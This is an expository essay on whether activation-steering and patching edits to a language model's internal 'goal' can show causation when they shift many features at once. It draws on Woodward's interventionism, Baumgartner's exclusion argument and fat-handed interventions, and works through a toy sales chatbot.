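# Fat-Handed Interventions: What a Goal Edit Shows When a Steering Vector Moves Many Features at Once

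## What steering does to a network, and what makes an intervention fat-handed

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves while it runs by adding something to the numbers it computes, without changing the trained network itself. People use it to raise or lower behaviors such as concision, refusal and helpfulness in language models (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*). Some researchers use such edits to test whether a suspected goal causes an AI system's behavior. A goal here means roughly an internal state that directs the system's behavior toward some outcome across many situations. The researchers edit the network's internal state to change the goal, then check whether the behavior changes with it.

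That is the logic of an ordinary experiment, and it has the same weakness, because an edit inside a network rarely changes only one thing. Philosophers call a manipulation *fat-handed* when it changes its target and also other variables that can affect the outcome. Goal edits are fat-handed in one unavoidable way, and usually in a second way that might be avoidable.

### Activations, features and directions

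A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand, for each word or fragment of a word. Each number is an *activation*, the output of one unit of the network for a particular input. The list forms a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The network also has weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are computed from the weights and the input, and last only as long as the computation.

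Each layer computes from the output of the layers below it, so changing the activations at a middle layer changes everything computed from them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) therefore treats a network as a complete causal graph, in which every neuron and every attention head (a component that moves information between words) is a node that researchers can intervene on. But the graph contains only the network's own parts, and none of its nodes is labeled as a goal.

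To relate a network's activations to anything like a goal, researchers talk about features. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the network's processing, that the activations encode, such as that the text is in French, that the user is angry, or that the reply will be a refusal. Often a feature is encoded as a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of units, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Ong and colleagues start from this idea, known as the linear representation hypothesis, and assume that each behavior has its own direction. Out of 67 behaviors, they found vectors that reliably shifted the intended behavior for 52 in each of two models and for 47 in a third. The failures may count against the hypothesis, but badly chosen prompts would also produce failures.

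Pushing along one feature's direction disturbs other features partly because the space has too little room to keep them all separate. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a model trained on a large share of all written text plausibly encodes far more than *d* features. For example, if three features lie in a plane and their directions are spread as evenly as possible, the directions are 120 degrees apart. A step of length 1 along any one of them is then also a step of −0.5 along each of the other two. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, but there are many more of them.

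Some features also tend to occur together in the training text, as formality does with politeness, so there is little reason to expect a network to encode them along unrelated directions. Even if the directions were orthogonal, steering one feature could still change the other, because later layers can combine features that an earlier layer represents separately.

### Building a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to a layer's activations to push behavior in a chosen direction. The standard recipe for making one is the *difference of means*. Collect prompts that bring out the behavior and prompts that suppress it. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer. Average the activations within each set, and subtract the second average from the first. With *v* for the result, *h* for the layer's activations on some new input, and α for a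 number that sets the strength, steering is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Ong and colleagues scale *v* to length 1, then multiply it by a further factor that makes strengths comparable across layers. They add it at every position in the prompt and reply, at one layer near the middle of the network (layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google). They also look for the range of α in which the model still produces normal text, because any vector produces gibberish when added strongly enough.

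A toy network shows what the subtraction picks up. Suppose a sales chatbot has a layer with three activations. The sum of the first two is the strength of the chatbot's selling goal, and the third encodes how cheerful its tone is. The average activations are (3, 2, 2) on prompts that call for a sales pitch and (1, 1, 1) on neutral prompts, so the difference of means is v = (2, 1, 1).

Now a customer asks a dull question about opening hours, and the activations are h = (1, 0, 0). Adding the vector with α = 1.5 gives

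h' = (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (2, 1, 1) = (4, 1.5, 1.5).

Steering raised the selling goal from 1 to 5.5, as intended, but it also raised cheerfulness from 0 to 1.5. This happened because the sales prompts were cheerier than the neutral ones, and the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of prompts, relevant or not. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would not help, because averaging removes only random differences, and sales talk is consistently cheerier. If the chatbot now answers the question about opening hours by recommending the premium plan, the cause may be the selling goal, the cheerfulness, or both.

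*Activation patching* is the other common way of editing a network. A researcher records some of the network's activations while it processes one input, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If the output moves toward what the first input produced, the recorded activations carried information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

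Activation patching has several other names, including "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on a network that recognizes sounds. The experiment replaces the activations of one feed-forward module (a block of units within a layer) at a time and tracks the network's scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain" to find the modules responsible for the answer "vacuum cleaner".

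*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching has "surgery-like precision" and permits "definitive causal claims". This is fair for activations, because a patch directly changes only the numbers it is meant to overwrite, but much less fair for features. In the sound-recognition network, each module outputs 768 numbers at every position, and patching all of them replaces everything they encode, whether or not the experimenter meant to change it. Subspace activation patching, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), replaces only the part of the activations that lies along the directions thought to represent a feature. It is more targeted, but it depends on having found the right directions.

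### Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Here, an *intervention* is a manipulation from outside a system that sets one of its variables so that an experimenter can see what else changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* quotes the methodologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1979 that "manipulation of a cause will result in the manipulation of an effect". Observing two variables move together establishes much less. An association between X and Y can arise because X causes Y, because Y causes X, or because a third thing causes both, as the philosopher Scheines (2005) explains in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*.

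A good experiment eliminates all but one of these explanations. Scheines's example is a trial of the herbal remedy St. John's wort for depression, in which a coin flip decides who gets the herb and who gets a placebo. People who like alternative medicine may differ from other people in ways that bear on their mood, but their preferences don't affect the coin flip. If the flip alone determines who takes the herb, it removes every arrow into that variable in the causal graph and leaves the arrows out of it in place. Any remaining association between herb and mood must then come from the herb's effect on mood.

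This works only if the coin flip can't affect the patients' mood in any other way. Suppose everyone in the herb group also gets a weekly talk with a sympathetic doctor. The herb group may then recover faster although the herb does nothing. Experimenters therefore want *surgical* interventions, which change one variable and affect the outcome only through that variable. Following the philosopher James Woodward, *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* describes such an intervention as a change in A where any change in B comes about only through B's causal connection to A. Woodward's formal definition adds further conditions, which the strictest view of goal edits applies literally.

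Scheines draws two diagrams of what goes wrong otherwise, captioned "Fat-hand Interventions". In one, the intervention acts on X and directly on the outcome, which invalidates the inference. In the other, the intervention acts on X and on a third variable Z, which affects the outcome. The doctor's talks are an example of the second problem, which Scheines thinks is manageable if we measure Z and check whether X and the outcome still go together among cases with the same value of Z.

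The remedy is hard to apply to steering. In the sales chatbot, each unit of α adds 3 to the selling goal and 1 to cheerfulness, so on a given input, any two cases with equal cheerfulness also have equally strong selling goals. Isolating the goal's effect would require a second edit that changes the goal and cheerfulness in a different ratio, such as one that raises cheerfulness alone.

The usual citation for "fat-handed" is this same paper by Scheines. The philosophers Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, cite it when they define a fat-handed intervention as one that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. The image is of a hand too thick to move one thing without jostling its neighbors. Scheines himself writes "fat-hand", and his main text doesn't explain where the phrase comes from. Two years later, the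 computer scientists Eaton and Murphy (2007), in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, treated it as an existing term for an intervention that "touches" many variables at once. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* attributes the technical sense to Woodward. Scheines's paper is therefore a reasonable citation, but people who worked on causal graphs were probably using the phrase before he published it.

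The difference between these definitions matters for steering. A vector that makes the chatbot sell harder and also switches it to British spelling changes two variables, so it is fat-handed in Eaton and Murphy's sense. But spelling presumably doesn't affect whether the chatbot recommends the premium plan, so the extra change doesn't confound the result. Extra changes are a problem only when they affect the outcome through a separate causal path, and this narrower sense of "fat-handed" is the relevant one for goal edits.

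Eaton and Murphy used data from human immune cells dosed with various chemicals, where a chemical meant for one protein may affect several others in unknown ways. Their algorithm infers what each intervention acted on at the same time as it infers the causal structure. On simulated data, it recovered as much of the structure as it would have with the targets known, given more samples. This result is encouraging but limited, because each simulated intervention acted on only one variable. It shows that the algorithm can handle an unknown target, which is a milder problem than a fat-handed intervention.

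Psychological interventions are a closer parallel to steering. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that attempts to change a person's mental states are likely to be both fat-handed and "soft", and that researchers lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from such interventions. A soft intervention nudges a variable without fully determining it. Steering is also soft, because h + αv still contains h and everything the input contributed to it, whereas patching replaces the old activations outright.

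### The base and the side effects

Cheerfulness got into the sales vector through the choice of prompts. A different kind of extra change would remain even with well-chosen prompts, and philosophers who study how wholes relate to their parts have described it.

Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of events in certain cells: potassium ions leave the cells, the pressure inside drops, and the tissue collapses. Because the folding consists of these events, no instrument, however precise, could make the leaves fold without changing the cells. Touching a leaf therefore changes both the plant's movement and the state of its cells, and on Baumgartner and Gebharter's analysis so does anything else that makes the leaves fold.

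The general relation is *supervenience*, a dependence that is not causal. A higher-level property supervenes on lower-level states, called its *base*, when it cannot change unless the base changes. The base, however, can change without changing the property. In the chatbot, the strength of the selling goal is the sum of the first two activations, so those activations are the goal's base. The sum cannot change unless at least one of them does, but going from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes both and leaves the sum at 1.

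Any goals a real network has presumably depend on its weights and activations in this way. An edit to the activations leaves the weights alone, so it can change a goal only by changing some activations in the goal's base. Those activations can affect behavior, so any such edit changes something besides the goal that bears on the outcome, which makes it fat-handed. This would be true even of a perfect steering vector built with complete knowledge of the network.

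A *side effect* is any change an edit makes to something other than the goal, part of the goal's base, or a consequence of the goal's change. The rise in cheerfulness was a side effect, and it was avoidable. Adding 1.5 × (2, 1, 0) would have given (4, 1.5, 0), with the selling goal at 5.5 as before and the tone unchanged. In a real network, directions overlap and nobody knows them all, so a vector without side effects may be out of reach for now, though nothing in the nature of goals rules it out.

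Ong and colleagues use the phrase "side effects" more broadly, for every change that steering one behavior makes to any other. For example, making a model more concise can make it seem less expert. This may be a side effect in the narrow sense, if the vector for concision also shifts a separate feature that governs expertise. Or it may follow from concision itself, since short answers leave less room to display knowledge. Measuring behavior alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The distinction hardly matters to someone deploying the model, since the change is unwelcome either way, but it matters a good deal to someone studying what the goal does.

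The distinction has a precedent in philosophy. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) used fat-handed interventions to explain how a whole and its parts can change together without either causing the other. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* then requires interventions to be fat-handed only because they reach across levels, and roughly surgical within each level. The finger on the mimosa would qualify if it had no separate effect on the rest of the plant.

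Applying any of this to a network requires knowing which activations belong to a goal's base. In the toy case, this was stipulated. If the third activation had helped make up the selling goal, so that a certain brightness was part of having that goal for this chatbot, the same addition would have had no side effect. For a real model, calling a change part of the base or a side effect is a claim about the network that can be wrong.

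The disagreement over goal edits depends on this distinction. If the unavoidable change in the base already spoils the inference, no experiment of this kind can show that a goal causes anything, and cleaner vectors would not help. If only side effects spoil it, better techniques and measurements may improve the evidence. Current edits certainly change the base of whatever goal they alter and very likely change other things too. What does a change in behavior after such an edit show about the goal?

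## The strict view: an edit must change the goal and nothing else

On the strictest view, a goal edit shows nothing about the goal if it also changes something else that affects behavior. This view comes from a literal reading of James Woodward's 2003 definition of causation. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, quotes that definition in full and draws out a consequence its supporters had missed.

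### Woodward's definition

Woodward defines a cause by what would happen under an intervention. X is a *direct cause* of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in the model stay fixed. The model is the set of variables someone has chosen to consider. X can also cause Y through a chain of direct causes, provided that some intervention on X would change Y while the variables outside the chain stay fixed. Philosophers label this definition (M). Woodward later added that X causes Y without qualification if it does so in at least one model.

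Suppose a model of the sales chatbot includes its selling goal, its cheerfulness, and whether its reply recommends the premium plan. The goal is a direct cause of the recommendation if some intervention on the goal would change the probability of the recommendation while cheerfulness stayed the same.

The strict view then depends on what counts as an intervention. Woodward's companion definition, (IV), sets four conditions, and a goal edit can meet some but not others.

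1. The edit must change the goal. Adding (0, 0, 1.5) to the chatbot's activations changes only its cheerfulness.
2. The edit must work as a switch: at some settings, it alone determines the goal, and the usual causes have no influence. Steering fails here because it is soft, so the customer's message still affects how strong the goal is. Overwriting the first two activations with the same numbers on every input would pass.
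3. Every causal path from the edit to the behavior must go through the goal. Call this the path condition. The vector (2, 1, 1) fails it if cheerfulness makes the chatbot likelier to recommend the premium plan.
4. The edit must be statistically independent of any cause of the behavior that acts along a path bypassing the goal. Call this the independence condition. Suppose a researcher applies the edit only when customers have asked about prices. The edit doesn't make them interested, but interested customers would get more recommendations anyway.

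Failing the switch condition does the least harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that gives people random amounts of extra income. Their other income still varies, but independently of the handouts, so the experiment can still be informative. The path and independence conditions are harder to give up.

### What goes wrong without them

Low air pressure makes a barometer read low and also brings storms, but the barometer does not affect the weather. Suppose pressure is low on half of all days, storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and the barometer always reads correctly.

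Without the path and independence conditions, air pressure would count as an intervention on the barometer. It causes the reading, and as long as the barometer works, nothing else does. When the pressure goes from high to low, the reading drops and the chance of a storm rises from 10% to 80%. If the model contains only the reading and the storm, there is nothing else to hold fixed, so (M) implies that barometer readings cause storms. The path condition rules out air pressure as an intervention because the pressure affects storms without going through the barometer.

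The independence condition rules out a less obvious mistake. An experimenter moves the barometer needle by hand, but checks the pressure first and sets the needle low on low-pressure days. The experimenter's hand doesn't affect the weather, so the path condition holds, but storms follow 80% of the low settings and 10% of the high ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a case like this against an older theory that only requires the manipulation to be a person's free act, since a person can freely choose to copy the pressure. If the experimenter flips a coin instead, storms follow 45% of both the low and the high settings, and the needle no longer appears to affect the weather.

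Goal edits can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher patches in a whole layer of activations from a conversation with a customer eager to upgrade. The patch strengthens the chatbot's selling goal, but it also strengthens its representation of the customer as wanting the premium plan, and later layers might produce the recommendation from that representation alone. The selling goal might then have no more effect on the recommendation than a barometer needle has on the weather. Any sensible account of what edits show needs a way to rule this out, and the strict view rules it out completely.

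### The exclusion argument

But the same conditions also exclude much more. Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009) argues that under these conditions, mental states cannot cause any physical effect of their own physical bases. His *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* (2010) repeats the argument in reply to the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who had claimed that Woodward's theory would let experiments detect such effects.

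Let M1 be a mental state, such as a decision to raise an arm. P1 is the brain process on which the decision supervenes, and P2 is the movement of the arm. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose M1 causes P2. By (M), an intervention on M1 with respect to P2 must be possible.
2. By the independence condition, this intervention would change M1 while remaining statistically independent of every cause of P2 that bypasses M1.
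3. M1 supervenes on P1 but is not identical to it. So neither causes the other, and M1 cannot change unless P1 changes.
4. P1 causes P2.
5. Because P1 does not cause M1, P1 reaches P2 by a path that does not include M1.
6. The intervention would therefore have to change M1 independently of P1, which supervenience makes impossible. So there is no such intervention, and M1 does not cause P2.

P1 bypasses M1 because the brain process makes up the decision, and a base doesn't produce what supervenes on it. A mimosa's collapsing cells, for example, don't produce a separate event of folding. If the brain process instead produced the decision, which then moved the arm, P1 would act through M1, and the independence condition would not apply to it.

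(M) has a separate problem because it requires the other variables in the model to stay fixed. If P1 is one of them, it can't stay fixed while M1 changes.

Jaegwon Kim had made a similar argument. He reasoned that if every physical effect already has a sufficient physical cause, a mental cause would be redundant, and that such redundancy is too rare to be the general rule. Baumgartner's argument assumes less, because it only requires P1 to be one cause of P2, even if P2 has other sufficient causes. Suppose that neuron A makes neurons B and C fire, and that either B or C is enough to make neuron D fire. An experimenter can silence C and stimulate B, or the reverse, and D will fire each time. Both are therefore causes of D on Woodward's definition, even though each is redundant when the other fires. A decision and its underlying brain process can't be tested this way, because nobody can change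 the decision without changing the brain process.

The same argument applies to a network. Let M1 be the chatbot's selling goal, P1 its first two activations, and P2 the probability the network gives to "premium" as the next word. Take the clean vector (2, 1, 0), which raised the goal from 1 to 5.5 without side effects. The edit still fails the independence condition, because it changed the first two activations and they affect the probability of "premium". It also fails the path condition, because it acts on those activations directly and they affect the output without going through the goal. To pass, the edit would have to raise the sum of the two activations to 5.5 without changing either of them, which is impossible.

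The conclusion covers only effects at the level of the base. In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Baumgartner allows that M1 could cause another mental state, M2, because P1 causes the base of M2 but not, strictly speaking, M2 itself. A researcher might try to use this exception by treating "the reply is a sales pitch" as a higher-level property that supervenes on the words. The goal could then cause the pitch but still couldn't cause any of the words in it, which is an odd kind of influence.

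### Leaving the base out of the model

Since (M) depends on the model, one could remove the activations from the model. A model containing only the selling goal and the probability of "premium" has no base to hold fixed. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* recounts that Eronen proposed a remedy of this kind in 2012.

Leaving the activations off the diagram doesn't help, because only (M) is relative to a model. The conditions in (IV) concern every cause of the outcome, whether or not it is in the model, and the activations still change whenever the goal does.

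(IV) could also be made relative to the model, so that an edit need only be independent of the causes the model contains. Baumgartner replies that edits confounded by ordinary common causes would then pass too. Suppose the model of the experimenter who copies the air pressure contains only the hand, the needle and the storm. The hand is then independent of all other causes of the storm in the model, because there are none. Moving the needle goes with a change in the weather, so the revised rule would wrongly count the needle as a cause of storms. It would also let a researcher avoid the problem of cheerfulness by leaving it out of the model.

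### What the argument is for

*Epiphenomenalism* here is the thesis that higher-level properties have no causal influence on the physical effects of their bases. This is the conclusion of the exclusion argument, but Baumgartner writes in the 2010 paper that endorsing it "is not my aim here" and calls it false. A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise. Baumgartner doesn't dispute the premise that P1 causes P2, which leaves two candidates, Woodward's definition and the claim that mental states supervene on physical states without being identical to them. Baumgartner doesn't choose between them, but argues that they are incompatible if mental states have physical effects.

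The exclusion argument shows only that anyone who applies the 2003 definition to goals, and treats a goal as distinct from its activations, must accept that goals do nothing. Baumgartner does not defend the strict view of goal edits. Baumgartner's later position is different but hardly more encouraging for experimenters. *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation* (2018) argues that if the mental supervenes on the physical without being reducible to it, no empirical evidence could show that it has effects.

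Identifying the goal with its base would avoid the problem. If the selling goal is a certain pattern of activations, there is no separate base to hold fixed, and the goal causes whatever the pattern causes. This is easier to accept for the toy chatbot, whose goal is defined as a sum, than for goals in general. A second chatbot with different weights could presumably have the same selling goal, even if its activations had little in common with the first chatbot's. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and it is a standard reason for thinking that mental states are not identical to their bases.

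### Ruling out goals in advance

The strict view would dismiss every experiment. That includes those in which cheerfulness might have caused the result, which is why the view appeals to people worried about careless claims. Better tools would not help, because the obstacle is not technical.

Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, counts some interventions as possible even when there may be no physical way to carry them out. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the oceans. Woodward still counts changing only the moon's pull as a possible intervention, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do. No theory could let us work out what would happen if a goal changed while its base stayed the same, because that supposition contradicts itself.

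In a 2008 paper, Woodward suggested that a causal claim lacks a clear meaning, and so isn't simply false, when the intervention it calls for is conceptually impossible. This blocks the exclusion argument, but as Baumgartner pointed out in 2009, it doesn't help people who think that mental states cause physical effects. Nor does it help a researcher who edits a goal to test a hypothesis, because if the required edit is impossible in this way, the hypothesis has no clear meaning either.

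Ordinary ways of changing someone's mind also fail to meet the 2003 definition of an intervention. Baumgartner's example is Shamus, who believes speculative assets promise high profits and is reaching for the phone to call his investment banker. Someone tells him about the credit crunch, and his arm relaxes. We would normally say changing his belief stopped the call, but the news also changed his brain state, so by that definition it was not an intervention on his belief. Instructing a chatbot to stop selling would fail for the same reason, since the instruction changes the activations.

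Whether a particular goal in a particular network affects its behavior seems to be a question for experiment. Baumgartner makes the corresponding point about mental states, arguing that something seems wrong with a theory of causation that settles the matter on conceptual grounds alone. Woodward agrees, and *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward 2011) replies that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) grants that higher-level variables would be causally inert if interventions on them had to leave their bases unchanged, but rejects that requirement.

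The strict view also gives us no way to distinguish a good edit from a bad one. Under this view, neither the original sales vector nor the clean one provides any evidence about the selling goal, and a researcher could know this without running either experiment.

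## The permissive view: changes in the states that make up the goal are no confound

No edit can strengthen the chatbot's selling goal while its first two activations stay the same. On the strict view, this means that no experiment can show what the goal does. Shapiro and Sober, Baumgartner's opponents in the 2010 paper, argued in 2007 that trying to change a mental state while holding its base fixed is the wrong experiment, because nobody could carry it out. Shapiro later described a better one. In Baumgartner's summary, the experimenter holds fixed anything that causes both the mental state and the behavior, then changes the mental state and lets its base change with it. If the behavior changes too, that is evidence that the mental state causes it.

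Woodward agreed, and revised his 2003 definitions to match in a 2011 preprint and a 2015 article. Controls rule out rival explanations, such as air pressure in the barometer case. On the permissive view, the states that make up a goal are not a rival explanation to the goal, because the goal cannot change unless they do.

### Exempting the base

Woodward's revision starts from a condition called *independent fixability*. A set of variables meets it if interventions could set each variable to any of its possible values, whatever values the others have. "Could" here excludes only combinations that definitions, logic, mathematics or metaphysics make impossible. Air pressure and the barometer needle meet the condition, because someone can push the needle to "low" on a high-pressure day. The selling goal and its two activations fail it, because no edit could produce activations of 1 and 0 together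 with a goal of 5.5.

One option is to apply the definition of causation only to sets that meet this condition. This would block the exclusion argument, which relies on a set that fails it. But Baumgartner points out that a theory that doesn't address whether goals cause behavior gives no support to the claim that they do. Deleting the base from the model, as Eronen proposes, doesn't help either, because the original conditions also cover causes that the model omits. Woodward therefore had to change the conditions themselves.

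The revised version, (IV\*), still requires that an edit change the goal and work as a switch. Its path condition now also allows causal paths through variables related to the goal by supervenience or definition, and its independence condition no longer applies to causes of the behavior that act through such variables.

The definition of a direct cause needs the same exemption. Under the revised definition, (M\*), X is a direct cause of Y if some possible (IV\*) intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while the other variables in the model stay fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition. Y's base needs an exemption for the same reason as X's. If Y is "the reply is a sales pitch", the words of the reply have to be free to change. Woodward described these features but did not write out the definition, so the wording of (M\*) is Baumgartner's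 reconstruction.

The vector (2, 1, 0), which raised only the selling goal, now meets the path and independence conditions. It reaches the output through the first two activations, but these are the goal's base. It still isn't a switch, but this matters little, since *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) notes that Woodward has also accepted definitions that allow soft interventions. The original vector (2, 1, 1) still fails if cheerfulness makes the chatbot more likely to recommend the premium plan. So the permissive view, unlike the strict one, gives researchers a reason to prefer (2, 1, 0).

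### Pigeons and drugs

Woodward and others defend the exemption with cases in which nobody would ask for the missing control. In one, a pigeon pecks at red things and nothing else, so it pecks at a scarlet object. The sensible way to test whether redness affects the pigeon is to show it red things and things of other colors. We can't make the scarlet object stop being red while keeping it scarlet, but that is no reason to conclude that redness has no effect.

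Drug trials work the same way. Patients who take a drug differ from patients who take a placebo both in having taken the drug and in having swallowed the molecules that make it up. No trial could vary one without the other, but researchers don't conclude from this that the drug does nothing.

Baumgartner doubts that these cases carry over to mental states. Being red is just being one of the red shades. The medical researcher assumes that a single process leads from pill to recovery, and that "the drug" and "the molecules" describe it in less or more detail, so there is no second process that could confound the result. But people who think a mental state is distinct from its base and has causal powers of its own believe in two causes. If the two could vary separately, we would insist on holding one fixed while testing the other. Baumgartner argues that the examples don't show why the worry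 about confounding should disappear just because they can't, but doesn't claim that no answer exists.

This objection is less of a problem for goal edits than for some theories of mind. Researchers who edit networks presumably don't think that a goal affects the output beyond what the network's numbers do. When they say that the selling goal caused a recommendation, they can mean that the activations caused it and that only their sum mattered. On that reading, the goal is about as closely related to its base as the drug is to its molecules.

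### Total cholesterol

The most influential example in this debate comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their hypothetical case, low-density cholesterol (LD) causes heart disease and high-density cholesterol (HD) prevents it, but researchers have measured only their total.

To see what follows, suppose that a person's risk of heart disease depends on the two amounts like this, with numbers invented for the purpose:

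risk = 0.02 × LD − 0.01 × HD + a constant

A treatment then raises total cholesterol by 10 units. Its effect depends on which sort of cholesterol makes up the rise.

| How the total rises by 10 | Change in LD | Change in HD | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-density only | +10 | 0 | +0.2 |
| High-density only | 0 | +10 | −0.1 |
| Half of each | +5 | +5 | +0.05 |

The parts are not confounders of the whole. The total is the sum of HD and LD, so it is an arithmetic mistake to demand that both stay fixed while we raise it. The same demand would also rule out effects that everyone accepts. If we had to hold the total and HD fixed while changing LD, LD couldn't change either, and we would have to conclude that it doesn't cause heart disease. Woodward used this consequence in the 2015 article and concluded that it is "inappropriate to control for supervenience bases" when testing what depends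 on them. Baetu quotes the passage in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*. Weslake adds that we can always define new variables in terms of old ones, so if we had to hold all of them fixed, nothing would cause anything.

But the example is also a problem for the permissive view, because "raise total cholesterol by 10" could describe more than one experiment. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*, meaning that it specifies the value of one variable but leaves open the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. In their version, total cholesterol can be low, medium or high. When it is medium, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 if HD is high and LD is low, but 0.8 if HD is low and LD is high.

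Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to report the effect of setting the total to medium. We could give the whole range, weight the possibilities by how likely each is, or say that we can't tell. We could also report one of the two numbers as if it were the only one, which would be misleading. A randomized trial would produce this last kind of answer, since nothing in the trial would indicate that the result depended on how the treatment changed the total.

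Some manipulations of a total avoid this problem. Spirtes and Scheines change their numbers so that the probability of heart disease is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high, whatever the mixture. Both ways of reaching a medium total then have the same effect on heart disease, an effect they call *determinate*. The effect on other outcomes may still be indeterminate, since a disease that depends only on HD would respond differently to different ways of raising the total.

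### What "strengthen the goal" leaves open

The chatbot's selling goal is also a sum, so an instruction to strengthen it is incomplete in the same way. For the customer who asks about opening hours, the first two activations are (1, 0) and the goal is 1. A researcher can raise the goal to 5.5 by changing them to (5.5, 0), (1, 4.5) or (4, 1.5). If later layers use only the sum, all three edits have the same effect on the reply.

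Suppose instead that each unit of the first activation adds 0.1 to the probability that the chatbot recommends the premium plan, and each unit of the second adds only 0.02. The three edits then raise that probability by 0.45, 0.09 and 0.33. The clean vector makes the edit to (4, 1.5), so a researcher who used it would report an effect of 0.33. This would be correct for that edit but wrong as a general statement about strengthening the goal, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the result.

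Researchers can strengthen what looks like the same goal in a real network in many ways. They can build vectors from different prompts, add them at different layers, or choose among redundant channels that carry the same information, as in one maze-solving network. If two edits strengthen a goal equally but affect behavior differently, the difference doesn't show whether at least one edit has side effects or the goal's effect is ambiguous.

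(M\*) requires only that some possible intervention on the goal would change the behavior, so the effect need not be determinate. Suppose the first activation affected the chatbot's recommendations and the second did not. The selling goal would still count as a cause, because raising it through the first activation would change the recommendations. But "the first activation causes the recommendations" would describe this network much better.

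This makes the permissive test easy to pass, and a researcher would learn more by comparing edits. If (5.5, 0), (1, 4.5) and (4, 1.5) all produced the same behavior, that would be good evidence that the behavior depends on the goal and not on how the network realizes it. The researcher could also change the activations without changing the goal, for example by going from (4, 1.5) to (1.5, 4). If only the goal matters, the recommendations should stay just as likely. With the unequal weights above, they would become less likely by 0.2.

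### Two structures that agree in every test

Baumgartner's 2013 paper also contains a more basic objection, which we can see by comparing two accounts of the chatbot. On the *goal account*, the selling goal and its base, the activations, both influence the output. On the *base-only account*, only the activations influence the output, and the goal changes with them but influences nothing.

Any edit that strengthens the goal also changes the activations, so both accounts predict the same output. They would disagree only about an edit that changed the goal but not its base, which would change the output on the goal account but not on the base-only account. Supervenience makes that edit impossible, so no experiment can distinguish them. Baumgartner argues more generally that for any structure in which a higher-level state affects what its base affects, there is another in which the higher-level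 state has no such effect, and no intervention can distinguish the two structures.

(M\*) nevertheless always favors the goal account. If an edit to the goal changes something that the base affects, the goal counts as a cause. This preference doesn't come from evidence, and Baumgartner sees two ways to understand it. It might be a claim about the world, that a higher-level state always causes whatever its base causes. But nobody has shown this, and an experimenter who assumes it is assuming what the experiment was meant to test. Or it might be a convention about how to draw causal diagrams. That would be harmless, but a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would be just as legitimate, and it would always favor the base-only account.

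Woodward replies that the two accounts do not differ causally, so there is no difference for evidence to reveal. On his theory, a causal claim is a claim about what would happen under interventions. Accounts that agree about the results of every intervention therefore describe the same causal structure, and it is a mistake to ask which is true. This is consistent, but it disappoints anyone who hoped, as Shapiro and Sober did, that experiments could refute epiphenomenalism.

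Woodward's answer seems good enough for people who study networks. They want to know whether the chatbot would sell harder if its selling goal were stronger, and the answer is the same on both accounts. The hypotheses they need to distinguish, such as whether the recommendations follow the sum or only the first activation, predict different results for edits that researchers can perform.

Baumgartner also works out that, under (M\*), a higher-level state has little independent influence. It directly causes only the first event outside its base, and after that its influence coincides with the base's. For the chatbot, this means the selling goal directly affects the activations in the next layer, and affects the reply only through them. Philosophers who want mental states to have causal powers of their own may find this too little, but we should expect it of a network whose layers compute one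 after another.

### Later replies

Weslake instead gets the exemption from a rule that a causal model may contain two variables only if interventions could set them independently. A model can therefore include the goal or its base but not both. An edit has to meet the path and independence conditions in every model that contains the edit, the goal and the behavior. The base can't appear in any of these models, so it never counts as a confounder.

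This avoids the problem with checking the conditions in a single model, where a researcher could hide a confounder by leaving it out. Air pressure and the barometer needle can appear in the same model, so some of the models that count include air pressure, and an experimenter who sets the needle to match the pressure still fails the conditions. Weslake also defends the restriction on the grounds that variables are candidates for cause and effect only if we could vary them independently, and that the same should hold for candidate confounders. Weslake does not claim that the arguments for this version are decisive.

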